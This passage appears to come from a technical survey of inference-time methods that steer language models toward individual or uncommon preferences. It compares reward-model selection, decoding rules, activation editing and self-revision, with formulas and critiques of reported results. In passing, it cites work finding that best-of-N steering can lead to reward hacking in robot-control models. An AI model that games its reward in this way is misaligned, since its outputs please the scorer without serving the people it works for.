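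RPS can be understood as an attempt to lower $C$ without training. Suppose the target prompt and four of its five neighbours each yield a suitable answer 2% of the time, and the fifth neighbour yields one 20% of the time. Five samples from the target prompt have a 10% chance of including a suitable answer, while one sample from each neighbour gives a 26% chance. If no neighbour is better than the target, $C$ does not change.

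Best-of-$n$ can raise or lower accuracy depending on the reward model. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each question from Phi-3-Mini, a small model, and used each of four reward models to select one. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the smallest reward model, with 1.4 billion weights, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the largest, with seven billion, raised it by 13.1%. Across three sets of questions, best-of-$n$ did worse than a single answer only with the smallest reward model. Best-of-$n$ is therefore less fragile than the theory's worst case suggests, at least where answers are simply right or wrong, but none of these tests involved personal taste.

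Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a cutoff and picks at random from the answers above it, favoring those further above. Its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. With the smallest reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain, and with the largest it gave up little, gaining 12.4%. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) starts from the idea that reward models overrate answers unlike those they trained on. Its cautious version of best-of-$n$ kept improving as $n$ grew, while the ordinary version improved and then got worse. But *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tested models that control robots, found that the softer rule helped only modestly with 75 candidates, and that no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

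### Can a program learn the selector from examples?

All these results take the scorer as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) instead ask when a program can learn to select from examples alone. Each example is a prompt with several of the model's answers, marked acceptable or not. The program must then pick an acceptable answer from a new set of answers with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$.

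If at least a share $\gamma$ of the model's answers to any prompt are acceptable, then

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

candidates are enough to include one with that probability. For a 95% chance, six answers suffice when half are acceptable, but the formula gives 75 when 4% are.

Whether the program can also learn to recognise the acceptable answer depends on how varied the possible preferences are. Suppose we have a list of prompts with two answers each, and mark one answer in each pair as acceptable. If, for every way of marking the list, some possible preference accepts the marked answers and rejects the others, then examples from one part of the list don't determine which answers are acceptable in the rest. The alignment dimension is the length of the longest such list. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a finite number of examples is enough for the program to learn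 if and only if this dimension is finite.

Preferences over a few attributes pass the test easily. If a user accepts every answer whose weighted sum of helpfulness and verbosity exceeds a threshold, the alignment dimension is at most three, because no straight line can divide four points in a plane in every possible way. If a user's preferences could follow any pattern over infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite and no amount of data is enough. This supports describing preferences with a few weights, as DPA and RPS do, provided the weights capture what the user cares about.

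The theory assumes a single correct set of acceptable answers. If users disagree about which answers are acceptable, each user would need their own examples, or the prompt would have to identify the user.

### How accurate are selectors for individual users?

Reward models are least accurate for the users who most need a good selector. *PAFO* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, accuracy for a user depended strongly on how many others in the training data shared that user's preferences. On another, accuracy was substantially lower for minority styles than for majority ones. Giving minority examples more weight tended to raise accuracy for the minority while lowering it for the majority. PAFO instead divides the data into groups, from minority to majority preferences, and trains a specialised reward model for each.

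Some measurements suggest that the problem extends to most users. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict how people would rate personalised answers. The models' rankings correlated only about 0.3 with the human ratings, and much stronger judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. Part of the shortfall comes from the ratings themselves, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately.

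A selector whose scores have a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the true values would lose most of the benefit of sampling. If true values and scores both follow normal distributions, a perfect selector with five candidates gains 1.16 standard deviations in true value over a single draw. The weaker selector gains about 0.36 with five candidates and 0.78 with a hundred, and it would need several thousand to match the perfect selector with five. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the selector is no less accurate on the highest-rated answers than on the rest.

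A specialised selector may do much better. The reward model in *PersRM-R1* (2025), which has seven billion weights, chose correctly in 93.8% of cases on the CCAT test set and 94.6% on CMCC. Both names belong to collections used to identify authors by their writing, so the task was probably closer to recognising a personal style than to judging what a reader wants. On the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, where answers differed in how well they met a user's own criteria, the best general model was correct less than 76% of the time. Larger models were consistently more accurate in the PersRM-R1 tests, but Ma and colleagues found little connection between size and accuracy.

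RPS avoids part of this difficulty because the user states the weights, so the scorer only has to rate helpfulness and verbosity correctly. For preferences that no list of attributes captures, letting the user choose among a few varied answers may still be the most reliable way to select an answer.

### What do the extra answers cost?

As an illustrative estimate, generating four extra answers per prompt would use as much processor time as a single round of training after about 480 prompts. Each answer took 16.8 seconds in the RPS tests, so four take about 67 seconds. MAESTRO, which trains a model on the preferences it serves worst, took 8.95 GPU hours, or 32,220 seconds.

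The break-even point is different for other kinds of training. Community Alignment fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model with SFT on eight A100 GPUs and then with DPO on sixteen, and each stage took one to four hours. The total is 24 to 96 GPU hours, equivalent to about 1,300 to 5,100 prompts.

These figures are rough because the hardware and the models differ. The 16.8 seconds also appear to come from generating answers one at a time. A busy service handles many requests together, and if that cut the compute time per answer by a factor of ten, the break-even point with MAESTRO would rise to about 4,800 prompts. The training times leave out failed runs, data collection and building reward models, and the RPS time leaves out scoring.

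One person who sends 20 prompts a day takes 24 days to send 480. Sampling also lets that person change preferences at any time without a new training run. A service that answers 10,000 prompts a day reaches the same point in just over an hour, or in half a day with the tenfold saving. If many of its users share an uncommon preference, training for it soon takes less compute than sampling.

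## Can generation itself be steered toward an uncommon preference?

Unlike RPS, methods that act while the model is writing can reach answers that sampling almost never produces. A language model writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. Suppose an answer suits the user only if the model makes ten particular token choices, each with probability 0.4. The chance of all ten is about 0.0001, so one such answer would take roughly 10,000 draws. If a program raises each probability to 0.8, that falls to nine or ten draws. It is hard to know which tokens to favour, however, because most reward models rate only complete answers reliably.

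### Comparing a DPO model with its starting point

Alignment-aware decoding (AAD) finds its direction in what DPO has already changed. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, take the probability ratio that serves as DPO's reward for whole answers and apply it to single tokens. If $c$ is the prompt plus the text so far, a candidate token $t$ has the score

$$\nu(t) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(t|c)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(t|c)},$$

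and AAD writes the token with the highest score. It considers only tokens whose probability under the DPO model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's.

One of their examples asks which breed of dog is smallest. After "The smallest", the DPO model's most probable next word is "breed", but AAD writes "recognized". Invented probabilities show how this can happen:

| Next token | SFT model | DPO model | Ratio | Above the cutoff of 0.05? |
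|---|---|---|---|---|
| breed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | Yes |
| recognized | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.0 | Yes |
| purple | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 10 | No |

DPO made "recognized" three times as likely and "breed" slightly less likely, so AAD selects "recognized". Without the cutoff, it would select "purple", because a small change in a very low probability can produce a large ratio.

Berdoz and colleagues want to stop the SFT model's habits from overriding what DPO learned. Suppose that, in the earlier example of three users, the SFT model wrote the longer answer 2,000 times as often as the bare list. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO optimum multiplies the list's odds against the longer answer by 1,024, so the longer answer is still about twice as likely as the list. A program that chose between the two whole answers by dividing each one's DPO probability by its SFT probability would always return the list. It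 would correctly follow the majority preference in the data, but the third user would never get the longer answer, which ordinary DPO still gave about two thirds of the time.

AAD also has no setting for a user's weights. A user can state them in the prompt, which goes to both models, but AAD then amplifies whatever DPO changed about the response to that prompt. If DPO never trained the model to follow stated weights, that change may be unrelated to them.

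AAD performs well when the goal is general approval. Berdoz and colleagues used DPO to tune four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on small parts of six preference datasets. They compared the answers using reward models trained on more data. AAD won 60% to 99% of comparisons against the same DPO models when those models chose the most probable token at each step, and 59% to 95% against best-of-2, which takes about as much computation. Under AlpacaEval's default judge, AAD won 44% to 77% of comparisons against ordinary DPO output, with the lowest figure coming from the smallest model.

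Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD) needs token probabilities from both the DPO model and its SFT checkpoint at every step, so it cannot be used with services that return only text. It can be used with Zephyr, the DPO model in the RPS tests, because Zephyr's SFT checkpoint is public. The ICML 2026 summary of *Alignment-Aware Decoding* recommends the method for making alignment cheaper when human labels are scarce, but none of the paper's tests involved uncommon preferences.

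### Amplifying a stated preference

A preference in the prompt changes a model's probabilities, though often by too little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, another ICML 2026 paper, measure the change and enlarge it. They treat the reward behind an answer as the sum of a part for the question and a part for the preference, then increase the weight of the second part. If $p$ is the stated preference, the score of an answer $y$ is

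$$S(y) = \log \pi(y|x,p) + (\lambda - 1)\log\frac{\pi(y|x,p)}{\pi(y|x)},$$

leaving out a discount factor for later tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ the score is the ordinary log-probability. Zhang and colleagues use $\lambda = 20$.

Suppose answer A has a log-probability of -45.0 with the preference in the prompt and -45.5 without it, while answer B has -50 and -52. A is about 148 times as likely as B when the prompt states the preference. But adding the preference raises B's log-probability by 2 and A's by only 0.5. The scores are $-45 + 19 \times 0.5 = -35.5$ for A and $-50 + 19 \times 2 = -12$ for B, so REAR picks B.

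REAR ranks text that the model has already written, without changing the token probabilities or needing a reward model. In the simpler version, best-of-16, the model writes 16 answers and REAR picks the best. Only the second version steers the writing, because it ranks unfinished answers in a tree search. The model writes several continuations, REAR keeps the most promising, and the model continues from there.

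The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and PrefEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model respects a preference the user gave earlier in the conversation:

| Test | Most probable token each time | Best-of-16 with REAR | Tree search with REAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference stated outright | 67.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| The same, 5 turns later | 13.3 | 29.9 | 33.4 |
| The same, 100 turns later | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
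| Preference only implied | 12.0 | 16.2 | 19.1 |

Five unrelated turns of conversation made the model ignore most stated preferences, and REAR partly reversed this. Amulet and Linear Alignment, two older methods that change token probabilities directly, scored 68.5 and 64.2 on the first test, so they barely helped or did harm. Best-of-n with REAR beat best-of-n with a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model on three of four tasks.

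These tests reflect individual wishes more closely than most. In one example, a person who dislikes games asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics, so the usual advice to turn study into a game is wrong for them. But the results are not broken down by how common each preference is.

The theory behind REAR gives little assurance for rare preferences. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's behaviour is optimal for some preference reward, but not that this reward matches what the user meant. If a model interprets "verbosity 71" as a topic to write about, the implied reward favours writing about verbosity, and setting $\lambda = 20$ makes the mistake worse. REAR is therefore most promising where a model interprets a preference correctly but gives it too little weight.

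Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, published at AAAI 2026, apply the same arithmetic to each token as the model writes. Let $P_1$ be the token probabilities without an instruction and $P_2$ those with it. SDA uses

$$\log P = \log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1),$$

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. For a single token this is REAR's score with $\lambda = 1 + ka$. Although the name stands for "steering-driven distribution alignment", SDA changes only these output probabilities and leaves the model's internal activations as they are.

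The constant $k$ sets the general strength, and $a$ depends on how good the model's first attempt was. The model answers once without steering, GPT-4.1 gives the answer a score $s$ of up to 100, and

$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-100/s}} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A perfect score gives $a = 0$ and no extra steering, a score of 50 gives $a = 0.46$, and a score of 25 gives $a = 0.91$. SDA also lowers the temperature wherever the instruction strongly changes the token probabilities.

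Xia and Deng tested eight open models with 7 to 70 billion weights and report average gains of 64.4% in helpfulness, 30% in honesty and 11.5% in harmlessness. Each gain is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, so a 64.4% gain with no ties would mean a win rate of 82%. The helpfulness and honesty figures leave out cases where the base model wrote gibberish. Including those cases, as the harmlessness figure already does, lowers the gains to 61.2% in helpfulness and 28.4% in honesty.

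It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the steering. The main comparison is with the unaligned base model, and neither that comparison nor the ablation tests the instruction alone, with $a = 0$, so some of the improvement may come from telling the model to be helpful. GPT-4.1 was also the final judge, although its earlier score affected only how strongly SDA steered.

Xia and Deng recommend SDA for personal preferences, but their evidence is that it gave more helpful answers to harmful questions. They measured three qualities that nearly every developer already trains for.

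### Mixing models trained for different objectives

Multi-objective decoding (MOD) accepts numerical weights, as RPS does, but it needs a separate model for each objective. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, run all the models on the same text and choose the next token by

$$\arg\max_t \prod_i \pi_i(t|c)^{w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the user's weight on objective $i$ and the weights sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log-probabilities.

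The rule follows from the reinforcement-learning optimum, in which a model tuned for reward $r_i$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}$. Multiplying several such models together, each raised to its weight, gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the optimum for the weighted reward. In theory, two models can therefore serve every mixture of two objectives without training on any of them. In practice the models are imperfect, and choosing token by token only approximates choosing the best whole answer. Lee and colleagues object that a combination rule produces the intermediate trade-offs, so training never optimises them.

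Shi and colleagues tested models tuned with PPO (a common reinforcement-learning algorithm), DPO and SFT. For two objectives, they varied the weights from one extreme to the other in steps of a tenth. Neither model had trained on the nine mixtures in between, so these were missing weights in the coverage-gap sense. MOD's trade-offs were generally better than those of Rewarded Soups, which merges the models' parameters and so isn't an inference-time method. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's total reward was 12.8% higher. Training a new model for each mixture still did better than MOD at balancing harmlessness and humour.

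Negative weights move generation further from what the models were trained to do. For the user who weights helpfulness at 0.8 and verbosity at -0.6, dividing by the sum gives weights of 4 and -3. This keeps the ratio between the weights but makes the reward count five times as much relative to staying close to the reference model. Shi and colleagues tried 4 and -3 on helpfulness and harmlessness. Compared with the helpfulness model alone, the helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68 and the harmlessness score fell from -8.26 to -13.78, both as intended. At 5 and -4, helpfulness dropped back to 7.49. MOD can thus serve a preference opposed to a model's training, at least up to a point. At exactly -45°, the two weights sum to zero and can't be rescaled, so a developer would do better to train a model for brevity.

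The mixing weights do not always give smooth control. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code by SFT with two 13-billion-parameter DPO models. Mixing weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15 raised the coding score to 45.1, compared with 41.7 for the code model alone. Nearly equal weights lowered it to 22.0, which was worse than any of the three models alone.

MOD needs no reward model during generation, but it must run every model it combines at every token, and those models must share a vocabulary. It also cannot steer toward an attribute unless someone has already trained a model for it.

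### Guarding against the worst weights

Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD) is for cases where the weights are unknown. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, set up a game between a model that tries to write well and an opponent that picks the weights under which it does worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \ \lambda \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi) - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

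$V_g$ is the expected final reward on objective $g$, and the last term penalises distance from the original model. The weights are non-negative and sum to one.

In the main tests, the model generates 16 possible continuations of 16 tokens each. For every objective, a separately trained value function predicts the final reward of an answer that continues from each one. The program starts with equal weights, shifts them towards the objective that is doing worst, and keeps the continuation with the highest weighted value. It repeats this process for the next 16 tokens, so the weights can change within an answer.

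In a test with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, GPT-4o compared each method's responses with the original model's on helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the worse of the two results decided each comparison. RMOD won 59.1% of the time, and the same procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. If GPT-4o judged responses to all 1,024 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so this test doesn't establish that RMOD is better than equal weights. When reward models were the judges, RMOD led the other methods by up to 20%.

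The method is slow, taking 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for a single answer. After fine-tuning on RMOD's answers, the model took 0.32 seconds and still won 57.9%, but that requires training.

RMOD protects users from answers that neglect one objective entirely. It does not adjust to each user's stated preference, so a user who wants brevity and a user who wants detail get the same compromise between objectives. Which objective counts as "worst" also depends on how the reward models scale their scores, since RMOD compares those scores directly.

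Son and colleagues tested RMOD on up to ten objectives from ValuePrism, a dataset of human values, rights and duties such as autonomy and compassion. The lowest reward on any objective stayed higher with RMOD than with equal weighting, though it fell for both methods as objectives were added. The ten objectives were the most frequent in the dataset, so the test did not cover rare values.

### Editing internal activations

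A program with access to a model's internal activations can push them towards a higher predicted reward before the model chooses a token. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, build on an earlier method of this kind, RE-Control. Both train a small network, the value function $V$, to predict from the activations how a reward model will rate the finished answer. While the language model writes, the program repeatedly adjusts a correction $u$ to its current state $s$:

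$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_s V(s+u).$$

The gradient $\nabla_s V$ is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Pref-CTRL takes 100 such steps. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the method requires training a value function.

RE-Control trains $V$ on individual reward scores. Pref-CTRL adds a loss of $-\log\sigma(V_{\text{preferred}} - V_{\text{rejected}})$, which trains $V$ to rank pairs and has the same form as the DPO loss. Another term keeps the values of the model's own answers close to those of preferred answers, to discourage steering toward unrealistically high predictions.

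Ashrafi and colleagues tested their method with Vicuna-7B and Hermes 3 8B on SHP, a collection of Reddit answers, and on HH-RLHF. Three models judged each answer against the human-preferred one in the dataset. For Vicuna on SHP, the method's win rate was 73.5% against RE-Control's 66.8% with a Llama judge, but only 53.7% against 53.5% with GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.1 as judge, the gains over RE-Control were 0.2 to 1.3 points across the four combinations of model and dataset, and ordinary DPO scored higher than the new method in all four. The paper marks even the smallest gain as statistically significant, but 0.2 points is two answers out of 1,000, which is far too few to support that.

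They also applied the value functions to two datasets outside their training domain, without retraining:

| Trained on | Tested on | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.7 | 32.3 |
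| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.7 | 35.7 |

The gains are all in the same direction but small. The exact Nectar percentages are multiples of one-third of a percentage point, which fits 300 prompts better than the stated 1,000. With 300 prompts, the differences are only five and six answers. The table also omits the unedited model, so it doesn't show whether editing helps at all on unfamiliar data.

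An unfamiliar dataset is a different challenge from an uncommon preference, because the prompts changed but the value function had still learned from a single general reward model. Serving a user at 45° would require a value function trained on that user's target score, or a separate value function for each attribute, with their gradients combined in a weighted sum. Ashrafi and colleagues list steering by several attributes as future work.

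### Criticism and rewriting

Test-time preference optimization (TPO) lets the model finish its answers and then revise them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use the following procedure:

1. The model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model reads the best and the worst and writes a criticism explaining why one beat the other.
3. It turns the criticism into suggestions for improvement.
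4. It writes five new answers that follow the suggestions, and the reward model scores those too.

The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the best and worst answers found so far, then returns the best. Two rounds of revision produce 15 answers in all. Unlike RPS, TPO can use the first candidates to write better ones.

Li and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model that had only undergone SFT, and two models already aligned to preferences. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult prompts on which a judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4:

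| Model | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, SFT only | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 |
| The same with TPO | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 |
| The same after DPO instead | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 |
| The same with TPO | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 |
| Mistral Small, 22B | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.8 |
| The same with TPO | 60.5 | 53.4 | 72.2 |

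The SFT model with TPO did better than the version tuned by DPO with the same reward model. But the raw AlpacaEval scores rose much more than the length-controlled ones. For the SFT model, the raw score rose by 23.7 points and the length-controlled score by 5.2. This suggests that many revised answers were longer, which would suit a user at 45° but annoy one at -37°.

Revision also used its samples more effectively than selection alone. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers to best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to best-of-60 in 57.5%. The slides for *Test-time Preference Optimization* report three datasets separately, and TPO's win rate against best-of-60 was lowest on Arena-Hard, at 53.5%. With 100 prompts per dataset, that result is indistinguishable from no difference.

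TPO depends on the model's ability to use criticism. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's reward scores fell with each round, so the 7-billion-parameter models in the RPS tests might fail too. Larger current models should be better at using criticism.

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes 9.3 quadrillion operations per prompt, compared with 72,840 quadrillion for training the DPO model. They describe TPO's computation as negligible, which is true for one prompt, but after about 7,800 prompts it equals the computation used for training.

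All these tests used general reward models, so they provide little evidence about uncommon preferences. But TPO could easily be adapted to rank answers by target score instead and include the user's weights in the request for criticism. For the user at -37°, the rejected answer would often be the longest, and the model could act on written criticism of its length.

### How do these methods compare with RPS?

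Mao and colleagues discuss how RPS differs from token-level guidance and activation steering, but their experiments compare it only with best-of-5, not with any method in this section. The main experiments on REAR and Pref-CTRL, both published later, also leave out RPS. The published win rates cannot be used to compare the methods either, because AAD is measured against another decoding method and Pref-CTRL against human answers, while SDA's figures are wins minus losses.

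Mao and colleagues argue that RPS is simpler because it needs neither the model's internal states nor an external guidance model. RPS does work without internal states, since it can use any service that accepts a system prompt and returns text. But it is doubtful that RPS avoids an external guidance model, because it selects with a reward model about as large as the language model.

REAR would be a good first method to compare with RPS. It accepts the same stated weights and could rank the answers that RPS generates. It would also test whether the weights in the prompt have any effect on Zephyr, because REAR measures how much they change each answer's probability.

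| Method | What it needs besides the model's text | Evidence on uncommon preferences |
|---|---|---|
| RPS | A reward model with a score for each attribute | Beat best-of-5 at most untrained angles, often narrowly |
| AAD | Token probabilities from a DPO model and its SFT starting point | None |
| REAR | Token probabilities with and without the stated preference | Gains on individual preferences, with no breakdown by rarity |
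| SDA | Token probabilities and an outside evaluator | None; tested on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty |
| MOD | Token probabilities from one model per objective, with a shared vocabulary | Followed untrained mixtures and some negative weights |
| RMOD | A trained value function for each objective | Aimed at the worst-served objective, without following a user's weights |
| Pref-CTRL | Internal activations and a trained value function | None; small gains on unfamiliar datasets |
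| TPO | A reward model, and a language model that can use criticism | None |
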